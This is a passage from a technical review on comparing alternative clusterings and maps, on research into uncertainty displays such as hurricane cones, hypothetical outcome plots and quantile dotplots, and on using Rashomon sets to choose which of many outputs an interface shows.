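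|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC / DEF and AB / CDEF | 4 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| ABC / DEF and ABCD / EF | 4 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| AB / CDEF and ABCD / EF | 3 | 4 | 0.47 | −0.07 |

The negative score means that AB / CDEF and ABCD / EF agree slightly less than chance would predict, although both keep A with B and E with F. The top two rows have identical scores, but C moves in one case and D in the other. Egger's figure for repeated runs of text-clustering software likewise doesn't show which documents moved, or whether the same ones moved every time.

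### What a consensus can hide

A co-association matrix keeps the information about individual items. For every pair, it gives the share of clusterings that put the two items together.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| D | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
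| F | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |

A and B are together in all three clusterings, and so are E and F. The placement of C and D varies. C shares a cluster with A and B in two of the clusterings, with D in two, and with E and F in one.

Many users will want a single grouping, or consensus, instead of a matrix. One simple rule is to link every pair that is together in more than half of the clusterings. This links A, B and C to one another and D, E and F to one another. It also links C to D, which joins all six items into one group. None of the three clusterings contained that group, and none put A with E.

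Stricter rules have their own problems. If we link only the pairs that all three clusterings put together, C and D each end up alone, although every clustering grouped each of them with at least one other item. We could instead choose the grouping that differs from the three clusterings on the fewest pairs, which is ABC / DEF, but it separates C from D, which two of the three clusterings put together.

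Hierarchical clustering, a common way to get groups from such a matrix, can give results that depend on the order of the items in the file. It starts with each item alone and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups, for example those with the highest average share in the matrix. A joins B and E joins F. Three possible merges then tie at 2/3: C with AB, D with EF, and C with D. If C joins AB, the result is ABC / DEF. If C joins D, there is another tie, and the result is either AB / CDEF or ABCD / EF. The "consensus" can therefore be any of the three original clusterings. Exact ties are rare with hundreds of clusterings, but near-ties cause a similar problem because a few extra runs can change the result.

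Stefano Monti and colleagues introduced a widely used procedure called consensus clustering in 2003, for data on gene activity. It works as follows:

1. Choose a number of groups, draw a random sample of the items (often 80%) and cluster it. Repeat this many times.
2. For each pair of items, count how often the runs put them together, and divide by how often both were in the sample. This gives a co-association matrix that allows for missing items.
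3. Reorder the matrix so that items that are often together are next to each other, and draw it as a grid of shaded squares. Stable groups appear as solid dark blocks, and contested items as intermediate shades.
4. Repeat the steps for other numbers of groups. Prefer a number for which most values are near 0 or 1, and stop adding groups when this no longer improves much.
5. Apply hierarchical clustering to the chosen matrix to get the final groups.

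The shaded grid would show a reader that the clusterings disagree about C and D, but the final list of groups would not. An interface that shows only the list leaves out the most useful part of the procedure. A clean grid doesn't prove that the grouping is right, because a clustering can be stable and still have the wrong number of groups, as in von Luxburg's example.

### Clustering the clusterings

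A consensus also blends groupings that made sense separately. Suppose 50 clusterings group Endert and colleagues' documents by topic and another 50 group them by month. Two documents on the same topic from different months are together in exactly half of the clusterings, so a rule that requires more than half will link only documents that share both topic and month. This produces many small groups that none of the 100 clusterings contained, and the user never learns of the two clear ways to organise the documents.

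Rich Caruana and colleagues proposed meta-clustering in 2006 for this kind of situation. Their procedure first produces many deliberately different clusterings, for example by giving the data's features different random weights before each run of k-means. It then measures the difference between each pair of clusterings as the share of item pairs that one groups together and the other separates (1 minus the Rand index). Finally, it clusters the clusterings, so that similar ones form a group. The user can look at one clustering from each group and then examine variations on the most useful one. In the example above, the topic clusterings would form one group and the month clusterings another.

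Meta-clustering can find only the alternatives that the runs produced. If every run used an embedding that ignores dates, no clustering by month would appear. Analysts can also easily mistake a large group of similar clusterings for a better one. If 90 of 100 clusterings sort by topic, this may just reflect the settings the analyst tried.

### Tools that show which items move

Several tools let users see where clusterings differ. One of the simplest is clustree, which *Clustering trees* (Zappia and Oshlack, 2018) introduced to help analysts choose the number of clusters. The analyst clusters the data into one group, then two, then three and so on. The program draws each result as a row of circles, one per cluster, and draws lines between clusters in neighbouring rows that share items. Each line has an "in-proportion", the share of the lower cluster's items that came from the upper one. If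 30 of a cluster's 40 items came from one upper cluster and 10 from another, the in-proportions are 0.75 and 0.25, and the program draws the second line more faintly.

When a real group splits in two, a strong line connects each new cluster to a single parent. Clusters that draw members from several parents suggest that the algorithm is dividing the data further than its structure supports. In a standard dataset of 150 iris flowers from three species, one branch stayed intact however many clusters k-means made. The other flowers split cleanly into two clusters when k-means made three in total, but when it made four or five, new clusters drew members from several branches.

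Zappia and Oshlack also coloured the circles with a stability score from another program. On artificial data with two clusters, the tree showed two clear branches even though no cluster scored highly. They demonstrated clustree on artificial data, the irises and 2,700 blood cells, but did not test whether it helps analysts choose better clusterings. With k-means, some movement between rows may come from the random starting points rather than the change in the number of clusters.

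Topic models need a different display. They describe each document as a mixture of topics, where a topic is a set of words that tend to occur together. Because a document can belong to several topics at once, the Rand index doesn't directly apply. *TopicCheck* (Chuang, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) matches topics from different runs by similarity and arranges them in a grid. As *User Ex Machina* (2021) explains, each column is a run and each row is a group of very similar topics. A gap in a row means the topic didn't appear in that run.

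*Computer-Assisted Text Analysis for Social Science* (2018) describes a TopicCheck grid for 50 runs of a 20-topic model on 13,250 political blogs. The top row, with words such as "Barack" and "Obama", had no gaps, so a researcher could be fairly confident that this topic didn't depend on the starting point. Gaps are harder to interpret because the topic may be absent from that run or merged with another topic, and a researcher would have to read the topics to find out which. The TopicCheck paper demonstrates the tool on social science questions, and several of its authors are political scientists. This shows that the tool can be useful to such researchers, but not that it helps them judge stability more accurately.

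*Interactive Unsupervised Clustering with Clustervision* (Kwon, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2017) presents a tool for comparing whole clusterings. Clustervision runs three algorithms, each with 2 to 20 clusters, and scores the results on five quality measures. It lists 15 high-scoring clusterings from a total of 58, leaving out near-duplicates. A strip of colours beside each one shows the sizes of its clusters. When the user picks another clustering, the points on the map stay in place and only their colours change, which makes it easier to see which items changed cluster. Users can also require certain items to be in the same cluster or in different ones, and the program then hides the clusterings that don't meet those requirements.

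The 2017 paper demonstrates this on 403 paintings by the television artist Bob Ross but includes no evaluation. A fuller account, *Clustervision* (Kwon, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2018), adds a case study with one team of medical researchers. According to Pilzer's slides about that paper, also titled *Clustervision*, the team studied 1,474 patients with a form of heart failure. An earlier study had found three types of patient. None of Clustervision's three-group results matched those types, but a five-group result contained all three plus two new ones.

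The new groups may be real, but the match is weak evidence for them. Someone who looks through 15 clusterings for a familiar pattern is more likely to find it by chance than someone who looks at one. Pilzer also points out that users have to right-click to compare two clusterings directly, which makes the feature easy to miss. The program then splits in half each item whose cluster differs between the two. In our example, comparing ABC / DEF with AB / CDEF would split only C.

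### Twelve analysts, one dataset

*Clustrophile 2* (Cavallo and Demiralp, 2018) reports the most informative user study of such a tool. The tool shows several clusterings side by side, each as a map and a coloured table of its clusters' average values. Its "Clustering Tour" uses distances between clusterings, much as meta-clustering does. The tour first proposes clusterings very different from the current one. If the user presses "I like it", it proposes similar ones with better separated groups. If the user presses "Very bad :(", it goes back and tries another direction. It measures difference with adjusted mutual information, a score that is also corrected for chance but based on how much knowing an item's group in one clustering helps you predict its group in the other.

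Twelve data scientists used the program to look for types of Parkinson's disease in a dataset with 8,652 rows and 37 features. Half had expertise in the disease or in neuroscience. Each had up to two hours to settle on one clustering and name its groups, and they took between 24 and 69 minutes.

No two of the 12 analysts chose the same combination of features, algorithm and number of groups. Three analysts ended with three groups, four with four groups and five with five groups. They kept between 13 and all 37 of the features. One analyst's groups were rigidity, slowness of movement and tremor. Another's depended mainly on which side of the body the disease affected. Cavallo and Demiralp consider the groups consistent with recent research on the disease, but they did not calculate how far the 12 clusterings agreed. An adjusted Rand index for each pair of analysts would have shown whether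 they had found similar groups of patients despite using different names and settings.

Only four people used the tour, and they looked at an average of 3.7 suggestions before liking one. One of them had not noticed that a feature about medication was dominating the results until the tour showed a clustering without it. The four also tried less common algorithms and settings than the other participants did, though they may already have been more adventurous analysts.

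Nobody did the same task with another tool, so the study can't establish Cavallo and Demiralp's conclusion that the program makes analysis faster and more effective. It does provide good evidence about quality scores, which four participants used. The scores often favoured two or three groups, fewer than one would expect when looking for types of a disease. Seven of the 12 participants said having to name their groups helped them reason about the result. One said naming "forces you to go beyond the superficial instinct of finding well separated groups".

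### Testing whether groups make sense

Clusterings can also be compared by whether people can name their groups and use them. The adjusted Rand index measures how much two clusterings differ, but not whether a person could use either of them. Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025) test this by showing people some of the texts in a group and asking them to work out what category the texts share, then apply it to other documents. If people can't find a category, or if it doesn't pick out the right documents, the group is of little use to them. This test could show that a clustering by topic and a clustering by month are both usable, even if their adjusted Rand index is near zero.

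*When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) proposes a test of whether topics are distinct. People see a set of words and judge whether it comes from one topic or a mixture. If they can't tell, the boundary between the topics may mean little to a reader, even if it is stable across runs.

Such tests take a lot of human work, so Hoyle and colleagues also gave their task to language models. On two datasets, the best models were statistically indistinguishable from a human annotator. This makes it practical to check many clusterings for groups that nobody could name, but the models can't replace a range of users. A model that responds like a typical annotator may accept a grouping by topic without showing that a third of the readers, like Endert and colleagues' students, would have sorted the documents by date.

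Language models can also do the grouping themselves. Once a model has assigned each text to one group, an analyst can compare its clustering with any other by counting pairs. Comparing only the labels would be misleading, because two runs might label the same set of questions "road safety" and "traffic accidents", or use the label "health" for largely different sets.

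## When does showing more uncertainty overload the reader?

Tools such as TopicCheck and Clustervision put many results on one screen, but their demonstrations don't show how much a reader can take in. The best evidence on that comes from experiments outside machine learning, in which people read storm forecasts, chemical measurements and bus arrival times. In most of these, the researchers knew the true probabilities and could check whether readers had understood them, which isn't possible for a clustering that has no correct answer.

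### Four causes of overload

| Cause | What goes wrong | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Clutter | Marks overlap or are too close together to tell apart | Errors as the number of marks grows; computer scores of how much colour, contrast and direction vary across an image |
| Working memory | The reader has to remember some outputs while looking at others | Performance on a second task; eye movements |
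| Inspection time | Each output takes time to look at | Time per output; number of outputs people view |
| Meaning | The reader sees a difference but doesn't know what follows from it | Comprehension questions; choices that have a known best answer |

Each cause can occur without the others. A grid of 20 well-spaced maps isn't cluttered, but looking at each one for ten seconds takes more than three minutes, and comparing two or three passages of text can take longer. By the last map, the reader may have forgotten the first. Even a reader who remembers all 20 may not know what to conclude from a cluster that appears in 12 of them.

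Working memory is the hardest of the four to observe. *Haptics in Cognition* (2026) describes the dual-task method, in which people do a second task alongside the main one, such as reacting to sounds, and the researcher measures how much their performance drops. A large drop suggests that the main task left little spare capacity. But the second task also adds effort. In *Searching Through Complex Worlds* (2026), adding one to a visual search raised average reported mental demand from 39.5 to 62.8 out of 100. A fair comparison of two displays therefore uses the same second task for both.

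Eye tracking avoids this problem. In *Fixation duration surpasses pupil size as a measure of memory load*, Meghanathan, van Leeuwen and Nikolaev (2015) had people search for three, four or five targets and remember which way each one pointed. How long people looked at each spot varied with the number of targets they had found so far. Pupil size varied with that number only when it exceeded the capacity of working memory, so pupil size may be the better sign of overload. The experiment used simple search displays, not charts.

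### Why effort and accuracy can diverge

In many studies, people rate how hard a task was, usually on the NASA-TLX questionnaire. They can do well on a task they rate as hard or badly on one they rate as easy.

People can make up for a harder task by working more slowly. In *Isolating Discriminant Neural Activity in the Presence of Eye Movements*, people looked for visual targets while keeping track of sounds. As the sound task became harder, they took much longer to respond to the targets, but their accuracy did not fall significantly, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the extra load. The visual task may have been too easy to reveal a drop, since accuracy was close to perfect throughout.

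Pahr and Di Bartolomeo cite a warning that the questionnaire's total score can hide which factor caused the workload. Scores on the separate scales can also be hard to interpret. In *Why Combining Text and Visualization Could Improve Bayesian Reasoning* (2023), people with low working-memory capacity rated the physical demand of a chart alone differently from that of a chart with text, although reading either takes almost no physical effort.

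*UncertaintyVis* (2026) found that average reported effort fell from 5.42 with plain text to 4.58 with uncertainty charts, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.073). The paper argues that the reduction is real because mental demand showed a similar trend. This is weak support, because people who find a task easier tend to rate both effort and mental demand lower. Ratings of frustration and time pressure did not differ significantly.

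Low effort also doesn't guarantee understanding, because a simple picture can be easy to misread.

### Hurricane cones and tracks

The US National Hurricane Center draws a storm's likely path as a cone. It sets the width from its forecast errors over the previous five years, so that the storm's centre should stay inside about two-thirds of the time. The cone widens because forecasts are less certain further ahead. It does not show the storm's size. The alternative is to draw an ensemble of possible tracks as separate lines.

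*Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017) compared a cone with a set of tracks as ways to show a storm's possible path. In an earlier experiment by Ruginski and colleagues, people who saw a cone expected more damage at later points along the centre of the path, while people who saw tracks expected less. The 2017 study tested whether people who saw the cone believed the storm was growing.

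The 179 students in the first experiment saw either a cone or tracks, with an oil rig at one of 12 places. Some judged how large the storm would be when it reached the rig, and others judged how strong its winds would be. At the centre of the path, people who saw the cone increased their size estimates by 0.69 steps more on a nine-step scale than people who saw tracks. The difference for wind estimates was 0.85 steps.

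Afterwards, 70% of those who saw the cone agreed that the display showed the hurricane getting larger, compared with 39% of those who saw tracks, a fairly large gap of 0.66 standard deviations. The tracks had a smaller advantage in conveying uncertainty itself. Only 53% of those who saw them agreed that the forecasters were less certain about later times, compared with 39% of those who saw the cone.

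The second experiment tested for an error that only tracks could cause. 43 students saw two oil rigs about 100 km apart and chose which would suffer more damage. One rig was nearer the centre of the forecast, and a track always crossed one of the two. Students chose the farther rig in 12 of 688 trials when the track crossed the nearer one, and in 304 of 688 when it crossed the farther one. Padilla and colleagues estimate that the probability of choosing the nearer rig fell from 99.7% to 64%.

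The nearer rig was always the better answer. The tracks are a sample of the storm's possible paths, and a different sample would put the lines elsewhere, so the density of lines in an area indicates its risk. People whose town happens to lie under a line might prepare for the storm while their neighbours do not.

A third experiment, with 35 other students, added the option "Equal Damage", which they chose in about a fifth of trials. In the rest, they picked the farther rig in 238 of 420 trials when a track crossed it, and in 1 of 481 when none did. The error therefore wasn't just a result of forcing people to choose a rig.

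Few of the students in the first experiment had experienced a hurricane, and they were told little about what the lines meant. Better explanations may help. In a doctoral dissertation, Padilla reports three experiments with 303 novices in which both the display's design and knowledge about it influenced such errors.

### Showing one outcome at a time

Another way to keep readers from fixating on a single line is to show each one only briefly. *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots* (Hullman, Resnick and Adar, 2015) tested an animation in which each frame shows one random draw from the possible outcomes.

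They recruited 288 people online and assigned 96 to each of three displays showing the amounts of chemicals in vials of seawater. The first had error bars covering 95% of the vials. The second was a violin plot, a shape that is wider at amounts found in more vials. The third was the animation, which advanced every 0.4 seconds and had buttons to pause or step through it.

One question was how often a vial would contain more chemical B than chemical A. Suppose A averages 50 and B averages 60, each with a standard deviation of 10. If the two are independent, B minus A averages 10 with a standard deviation of √(10² + 10²), or about 14.1, so B is higher 76% of the time. People looking at error bars have to calculate this or guess, but with the animation they can count the frames in which B is higher.

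| Question | Correct answer | Average error, animation | Average error, violin plot | Average error, error bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B above A (averages 40 and 45) | 59% | 11 points | 37 points | 38 points |
| B above A (averages 50 and 60) | 76% | 13 points | 35 points | 42 points |
| B above A (averages 80 and 85, narrow spread) | 96% | 9 points | 45 points | 54 points |
| B above A (averages 55 and 60, strongly correlated) | 85% | 10 points | 63 points | 60 points |
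| B the largest of three | 66% | 14 points | 37 points | 36 points |

The comparison in the fourth row isn't entirely fair to the static displays, because each error bar or violin describes one chemical separately and can't show that the amounts of A and B rose and fell together from vial to vial. Someone who assumed the two amounts were independent and calculated perfectly would have answered 59%, which is 26 points too low. The actual errors were more than twice that, so readers also struggled with the information the displays did show.

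People did worse with the animation on a simpler question. When they estimated the average for one chemical with widely spread values, they were off by 9.6 parts per million with the animation, 4.2 with violin plots and 2.1 with error bars, which mark the average directly.

Part of this error comes from seeing only some of the frames. The standard error of the average after n frames is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation. With σ = 17, it is 5.4 after ten frames and 1.8 after 89, the median number people viewed per screen. Watching 89 frames takes about 36 seconds, and halving the standard error would take four times as long. But 1.8 is far below the error of 9.6, so most of that error probably came from the difficulty of combining the frames in memory.

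People who saw the animation took an average of 523 seconds to finish the study, compared with about 480 for the others, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data* (Kale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) extended the tests from comparing quantities to judging trends.

### Twenty dots or a hundred

Someone hurrying to a bus stop can't watch an animation for half a minute. Kay, Kola and colleagues designed a still display for this situation, the quantile dotplot (*When (ish) is My Bus?*, 2016). The program divides the possible arrival times into equally likely slices, for example 20, and draws one dot for each slice at a typical time within it. Dots for similar times stack in columns. With 20 dots, each one represents a 5% chance, so if three dots lie left of the eight-minute mark, the bus has about a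 15% chance of coming before then.

In an online experiment, 541 people, most of them users of a bus app called OneBusAway, estimated such chances from four displays: a smooth probability curve, a dotplot with 20 dots, a dotplot with 100 dots and a row of 50 stripes. When the true chance was 50%, their estimates had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points with 20 dots, 13 with either the curve or 100 dots, and 16 with stripes. Estimates from the curve varied about 1.15 times as much as estimates from 20 dots (95% interval 1.04 to 1.26).

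The improvement is small, and the 100-dot version did not match it. People can tell how many objects are in a group of up to about five without counting them, and columns in the 20-dot version rarely had more than five dots. With 100 dots, people probably judged the overall shape instead of counting, as they would with a curve.

Of the people who commented on whether the displays suited a quick glance, more felt overwhelmed than found them easy. Most commenters doubted they could use the displays while walking to a bus stop. Yet their answers were mostly close to correct, so feeling overwhelmed did not mean they had misunderstood. Their doubts could still be justified, because nobody tested the displays on people who were walking.

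Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, asked whether better estimates lead to better decisions. Each of 408 people saw one of ten displays and decided 40 times when to go to the bus stop. In one scenario they earned 8 coins for each minute of television at home and 14 for each minute at brunch with friends, and lost 14 for each minute at the stop. The coins determined a cash bonus. The researchers scored each decision as:

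Decision quality = expected payoff of the chosen time / highest expected payoff at any time

This formula scores the choice itself, so a person who chose well but missed the bus still scores well. With 50 dots, decisions averaged 97% of the best possible payoff, 5 percentage points more than with only a single predicted time (95% interval 2 to 8). They were also more consistent, with a standard deviation of 3 points, 4 points lower than with the single time.

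A curve showing the chance of still catching the bus at each moment did nearly as well as 50 dots, and so did 20 dots. This is compatible with Kay and colleagues' result, because neither experiment compared 20, 50 and 100 dots on the same task. The average gain of five points was modest because people without any uncertainty display already made reasonable choices.

Decisions made with the best displays also improved with practice, by about 5 points over the 40 trials, while those made without uncertainty information hardly improved. A study that records only people's first reactions may therefore overestimate how much a new display will burden them.

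### False borders and single cases

A summary is quick to read because it replaces many outcomes with a few marks, but those marks can suggest divisions that aren't in the data. A town just inside a hurricane forecast cone has almost the same risk as one just outside, but the line makes their risks look different. In seminar slides, Padilla explains that intervals create "conceptual categories".

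Text that gives a single probability has a similar limitation. It suits only some decisions, and the reader can't recover the rest of the distribution from it. Fernandes and colleagues showed some people a sentence giving the chance that the bus would arrive at a certain time or later. Versions with a 60% or 99% chance worked nearly as well as showing 20 dots, but the version with an 85% chance was little better than no uncertainty information.

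Samples preserve the spread, including gaps and unusual cases, but a reader with a particular place or item in mind may focus on whichever sample touches it. Conversely, *The Whole Warps the Parts* (2026) reports that a group of marks can distort how people read one mark within it. In its experiments, no way of directing attention consistently removed this distortion, and the results suggest that interaction can change the kind of error instead of eliminating it.

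The same trade-off probably applies to alternative clusterings, though none of these experiments tested this. A consensus grouping can hide that some items changed cluster in many runs. If an official instead sees 12 clusterings, the one that puts all the asthma questions together may seem the most convincing simply because the official was looking for asthma.

The results suggest matching the display to the question. Someone who needs a simple average may do best with a summary, while someone comparing uncertain quantities may do better with samples. Padilla and colleagues recommend ensembles of tracks for judging patterns and areas, but advise caution in using them for decisions about a single point.

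### Overload with only 50 items

A display can confuse people even when it contains few items. In *Eliciting Model Steering Interactions from Users via Data and Visual Design Probes*, Crisan, Shang and Brochu (2023) asked data analysts to correct a model that sorted 50 films by genre. The analysts could move, recolour or resize the marks for films in a table, a bar chart, a scatter plot and a dot chart. A researcher played the part of the model and changed the charts by hand in response.

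In a pilot with four people, too much variability in how charts represented the data proved disorienting, and the researchers made the charts more consistent before the main study. This variability was not in a model's results, so the pilot doesn't show how many alternative outputs people can handle. An interface that shows several outputs side by side could likewise keep colours, labels and scales the same in every panel, so that any visible difference comes from the outputs.

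Participants generally found the scatter plot the hardest to reason about. Many expected each axis to stand for something concrete, such as age or height, but the positions imitated a projection of an embedding. One person pointed out that moving a film would change its distance to every other film. Another preferred the bar chart because there was "too much freedom in the scatter plot". Fifty points are not many, so the main difficulty was working out what a position or a movement meant, and showing fewer points would not have solved that.

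### Remedies and their tests

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman summed up the best-known remedy in 1996: "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". For a set of clusterings, the overview could show a consensus grouping and mark the contested items, and clicking an item could show the clusterings that disagree about it. This design reduces clutter and inspection time, but only readers who click will see the details.

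Many readers may not ask for more detail when it's optional. In the seawater experiment, 35% of people with the animation used the pause or step buttons on the first screen, but only about 10% used them on later screens. Hullman and colleagues found no significant link between using the buttons and making smaller errors. People chose whether to use the buttons and could see every outcome without them, so this isn't a proper test of details on demand.

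In one bus study, Kay and colleagues rejected an early design that put the predicted time at the edge of the screen, because users could read it and pay too little attention to the uncertainty. They moved the prediction onto the distribution so that anyone looking for the time would see both. In another, Fernandes and colleagues tested a probability curve with the middle 50% marked, which let people choose between a rough range and the full shape, but it did not perform as well as the best dotplots. Designers who want readers to notice disagreement should therefore include some of it in the overview.

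Which details an interface should put behind a click also depends on the reader. In the film study, analysts with training in machine learning wanted performance figures to help them judge the effect of a change, while those without this training preferred explanations of the model's behaviour.

Filtering has more direct support. The comparison of 20 and 100 dots showed that fewer marks can make estimates more precise, as long as they still represent the whole distribution. *Uncertainty Visualizations of Hurricane Forecasts*, a designer's portfolio page, similarly describes selecting a representative subset of possible storm positions. It reports that people read the result more accurately than the cone, but gives no figures.

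Grouping similar outputs could help, as short columns of dots do, because a reader can take in four or five groups at once more easily than 50 separate outputs. The evidence for this is only indirect, since none of these experiments grouped similar outputs and measured the effect.

Fading gives less important marks a weaker colour or removes them gradually. Padilla and colleagues suggest that fading out storm tracks over time might make single tracks less prominent, but their study didn't test this. In *Thinking About the Weather* (2010), making the relevant information on weather maps stand out improved accuracy only after people had learned the meteorological principles behind the task, so readers also need to know what the emphasised marks mean.

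Fading rare cases is riskier with machine-learning outputs than with storm tracks. In a well-made forecast ensemble, a path that few tracks follow is unlikely. But a clustering may be rare only because of the settings the analyst tried, so fading it could hide a useful alternative.

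## Which of several hundred outputs should an interface show?

A designer facing something like Meier and Glinka's 448 outputs has to decide first which outputs fit the data well enough to keep, and then which few of those differ enough from one another to be worth a user's time.

### Setting the quality limit

Most machine-learning methods score a result with a loss, a number that is lower when the result fits the data better. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, define the Rashomon set as the models of a chosen kind that perform about as well as the best one. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a Japanese film that gives four accounts of the same murder. With a tolerance δ, the rule is:

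Rashomon set = all outputs with loss ≤ lowest loss + δ

The tolerance determines what the user can see. Suppose eight runs group the same citizens' questions as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Output | Groups the questions by | Loss | Distance from output 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Topic | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | Topic | 1.01 | 0.02 |
| 3 | Topic | 1.01 | 0.02 |
| 4 | Topic | 1.02 | 0.02 |
| 5 | People affected | 1.04 | 0.30 |
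| 6 | People affected | 1.05 | 0.30 |
| 7 | Place | 1.09 | 0.40 |
| 8 | Nothing recognisable | 1.30 | 0.50 |

A tolerance of 0.02 keeps four outputs, but they are all versions of one idea. At 0.05 the user also sees a grouping by the people affected, and at 0.10 a grouping by place. At 0.30 the user also sees the poor output. No formula gives the right tolerance, but it should be at least as large as the variation in the best configuration's loss between seeds.

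Something similar can happen with real data. Rudin and colleagues compared seven kinds of model that predict whether people will default on a loan. Average accuracy ranged only from 70% to 74%, yet the models relied on different information. Scrambling one variable, the share of their credit limit that people use, raised one model's loss by 23% and left another's unchanged.

The rule requires comparable losses, but t-SNE and MDS minimise different quantities, so a designer can't rank their outputs together by loss. A shared measure, such as the proportion of each text's neighbours that stay close on the map, would allow a single ranking but would favour t-SNE, which is designed to preserve neighbours. Meier and Glinka's outputs also come from several embedding models, which identify different neighbours for the same text. Filtering each kind of output separately may be fairer.

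### Rashomon sets of maps

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Rashomon Effect for Visualizing High-Dimensional Data*, extend the idea from predictive models to projections, and define the set in two ways. The loss-based definition is the rule above, applied to one projection method. The graph-based definition compares each map with a collection of maps already known to be good:

1. The program finds each item's nearest neighbours in the original data (50 in the experiments).
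2. It rescales every map to the same overall size and gives each pair of neighbours a weight, W = (d² + γ) / (d² + γ + 1), where d is their distance on the map and γ is a small constant. The weight is near 0 for a pair that almost touches and near 1 for a distant pair. Pairs that aren't neighbours in the data get a weight of 1 on every map.
3. It compares two maps by their soft Jaccard distance, 1 − Σ[min(W₁, W₂) / (W₁ + W₂)] / Σ[max(W₁, W₂) / (W₁ + W₂)], which is 0 when all the weights match.
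4. It keeps a map if the average distance to the maps in the collection is no more than a tolerance ε.

For example, take two pairs of neighbours and ignore γ. One pair is 0.5 apart on the first map and 2 apart on the second, so its weights are 0.2 and 0.8. The other pair is 1 apart on both maps, with weights of 0.5. The top sum is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, the bottom sum is 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, and the soft Jaccard distance is 1 − 0.7/1.3, or 0.46.

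Unlike Procrustes distance, this measure ignores where whole clusters lie relative to one another. That suits t-SNE and UMAP, which don't arrange clusters reliably. But the sums as defined include all pairs, and pairs that aren't neighbours always count as agreement. Adding 98 such pairs to the example reduces the distance from 0.46 to 0.01. A sensible ε therefore depends on how many of the dataset's pairs are neighbours.

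The graph-based definition can also remove the alternatives a user most needs. Suppose nine of the ten maps in the collection are nearly identical and the tenth is 0.4 away from each of them. The tenth has an average distance of 0.36 and the others 0.04, so a tolerance of 0.1 excludes the tenth map even if it has the lowest loss. Sun and colleagues found that their two definitions behaved similarly in practice, but they built each set with a single projection method at its default settings, which makes an unusual but good map less likely.

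#### Choosing a map with readable axes

If many maps are about equally good, an analyst can ask for one that is easier to read. Sun and colleagues do this by adding a penalty to the loss. One version turns the map towards the principal components, the directions that PCA finds:

Total loss = projection loss + λ × average of (1 − cos θ)²

θ is the angle between the direction from one item to another on the map and the same direction on a PCA map. λ sets the strength of the penalty. The average leaves out pairs of near neighbours, so the penalty affects the overall layout and mostly leaves local groups alone.

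To test this, Sun and colleagues took the centres of known classes and counted how often the map and PCA agreed on which of two centres was closer to a third. Agreement rose in 41 of 50 combinations of dataset and method and fell slightly in five. Most changes were small, and the largest was from 0.65 to 0.93, for points on the surface of an aeroplane.

The other version aligns the horizontal axis with a concept the user supplies. For clothing images, the axis ran from footwear on the left to items worn higher on the body on the right, even though the program had labels for only 10% of the images. Quality scores stayed about the same. With handwritten digits, however, a strong penalty and few labels together broke the clusters apart.

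Sun and colleagues note that a concept at odds with the data will raise the projection loss, but they leave a formal test for future work. If an official asks for an axis running from local to national questions, the program will try to produce one, so even an axis that passes such a test isn't evidence that citizens think in those terms.

#### Building a consensus from stable neighbours

Sun and colleagues also use the Rashomon set to build one improved map. They look for pairs of neighbours that stay close on many maps, and give each pair a score on each map:

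Score = d + λσ if d is no greater than a typical distance M, otherwise m + λσ

Here d is the pair's distance on that map, and σ measures how much that distance varies between maps. The pair's largest distance on any map is m, and λ (a separate setting from the one above) is the penalty for variation. The program averages the scores over the maps and keeps each item's lowest-scoring neighbours, for example 10 of 50. It then runs the projection method again with only those neighbours.

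Suppose one pair is 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 apart on three maps, and another is 0.1, 0.1 and 1.3 apart. Both average 0.5. With M and λ equal to 1, the steady pair scores 0.58 and the unsteady pair 1.19, so the program prefers the steady one. (Sun and colleagues estimate σ, m and M from a separate set of maps, but the example uses the same three.)

For each projection method and task, the researchers made 235 candidate maps, using 47 penalty strengths with five seeds each. They then removed the maps whose loss had clearly risen, and the remaining maps formed the Rashomon set. As few as five maps were enough to produce a better consensus. On handwritten digits, the program dropped misleading pairs, such as a 5 with a 3, and the new map separated the digits more cleanly.

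These tests involved no users and measured improvement with quality metrics. The three metrics for the consensus maps all depend on known classes, such as which digit an image shows, and the Flemish questions have no such classes. One of the metrics, the silhouette score, fell slightly for some methods on two datasets. Computing one consensus takes five maps, but the tests did not examine how many alternatives a person should see.

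### Choosing outputs that differ

In the invented example, a tolerance of 0.10 leaves seven outputs. If the screen has room for two and shows those with the best scores, the user sees outputs 1 and 2, which are almost the same and could look like independent confirmation of each other.

Other rules use the distances between outputs. Suppose two outputs are 0.02 apart if they group by the same thing and 0.25 apart if one groups by people and the other by place, while output 8 is 0.50 from every other output. When outputs tie, the program takes the one with the lower loss.

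| Rule | How it chooses | Two outputs chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Best score | Takes the lowest losses | 1 and 2 (topic, topic) |
| Medoids | Minimises the total distance from every output to the nearest chosen one | 1 and 5 (topic, people) |
| Farthest first | Starts with the best output, then adds the one farthest from those already chosen | 1 and 7 (topic, place) |
| Even spacing | Orders outputs by distance from the best one and picks at equal intervals | 1 and 7 (topic, place) |

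A medoid is a real output in the middle of a group of similar ones. Medoids represent what the runs usually produced. If 40 more runs grouped by place, the medoids would become one grouping by topic and one by place, even though the questions had not changed.

Extra copies don't affect the farthest-first rule, but unusual outputs do, so the quality filter has to come first. Without it, the designer would choose output 8 straight after output 1, because the worst output is also the most different from output 1.

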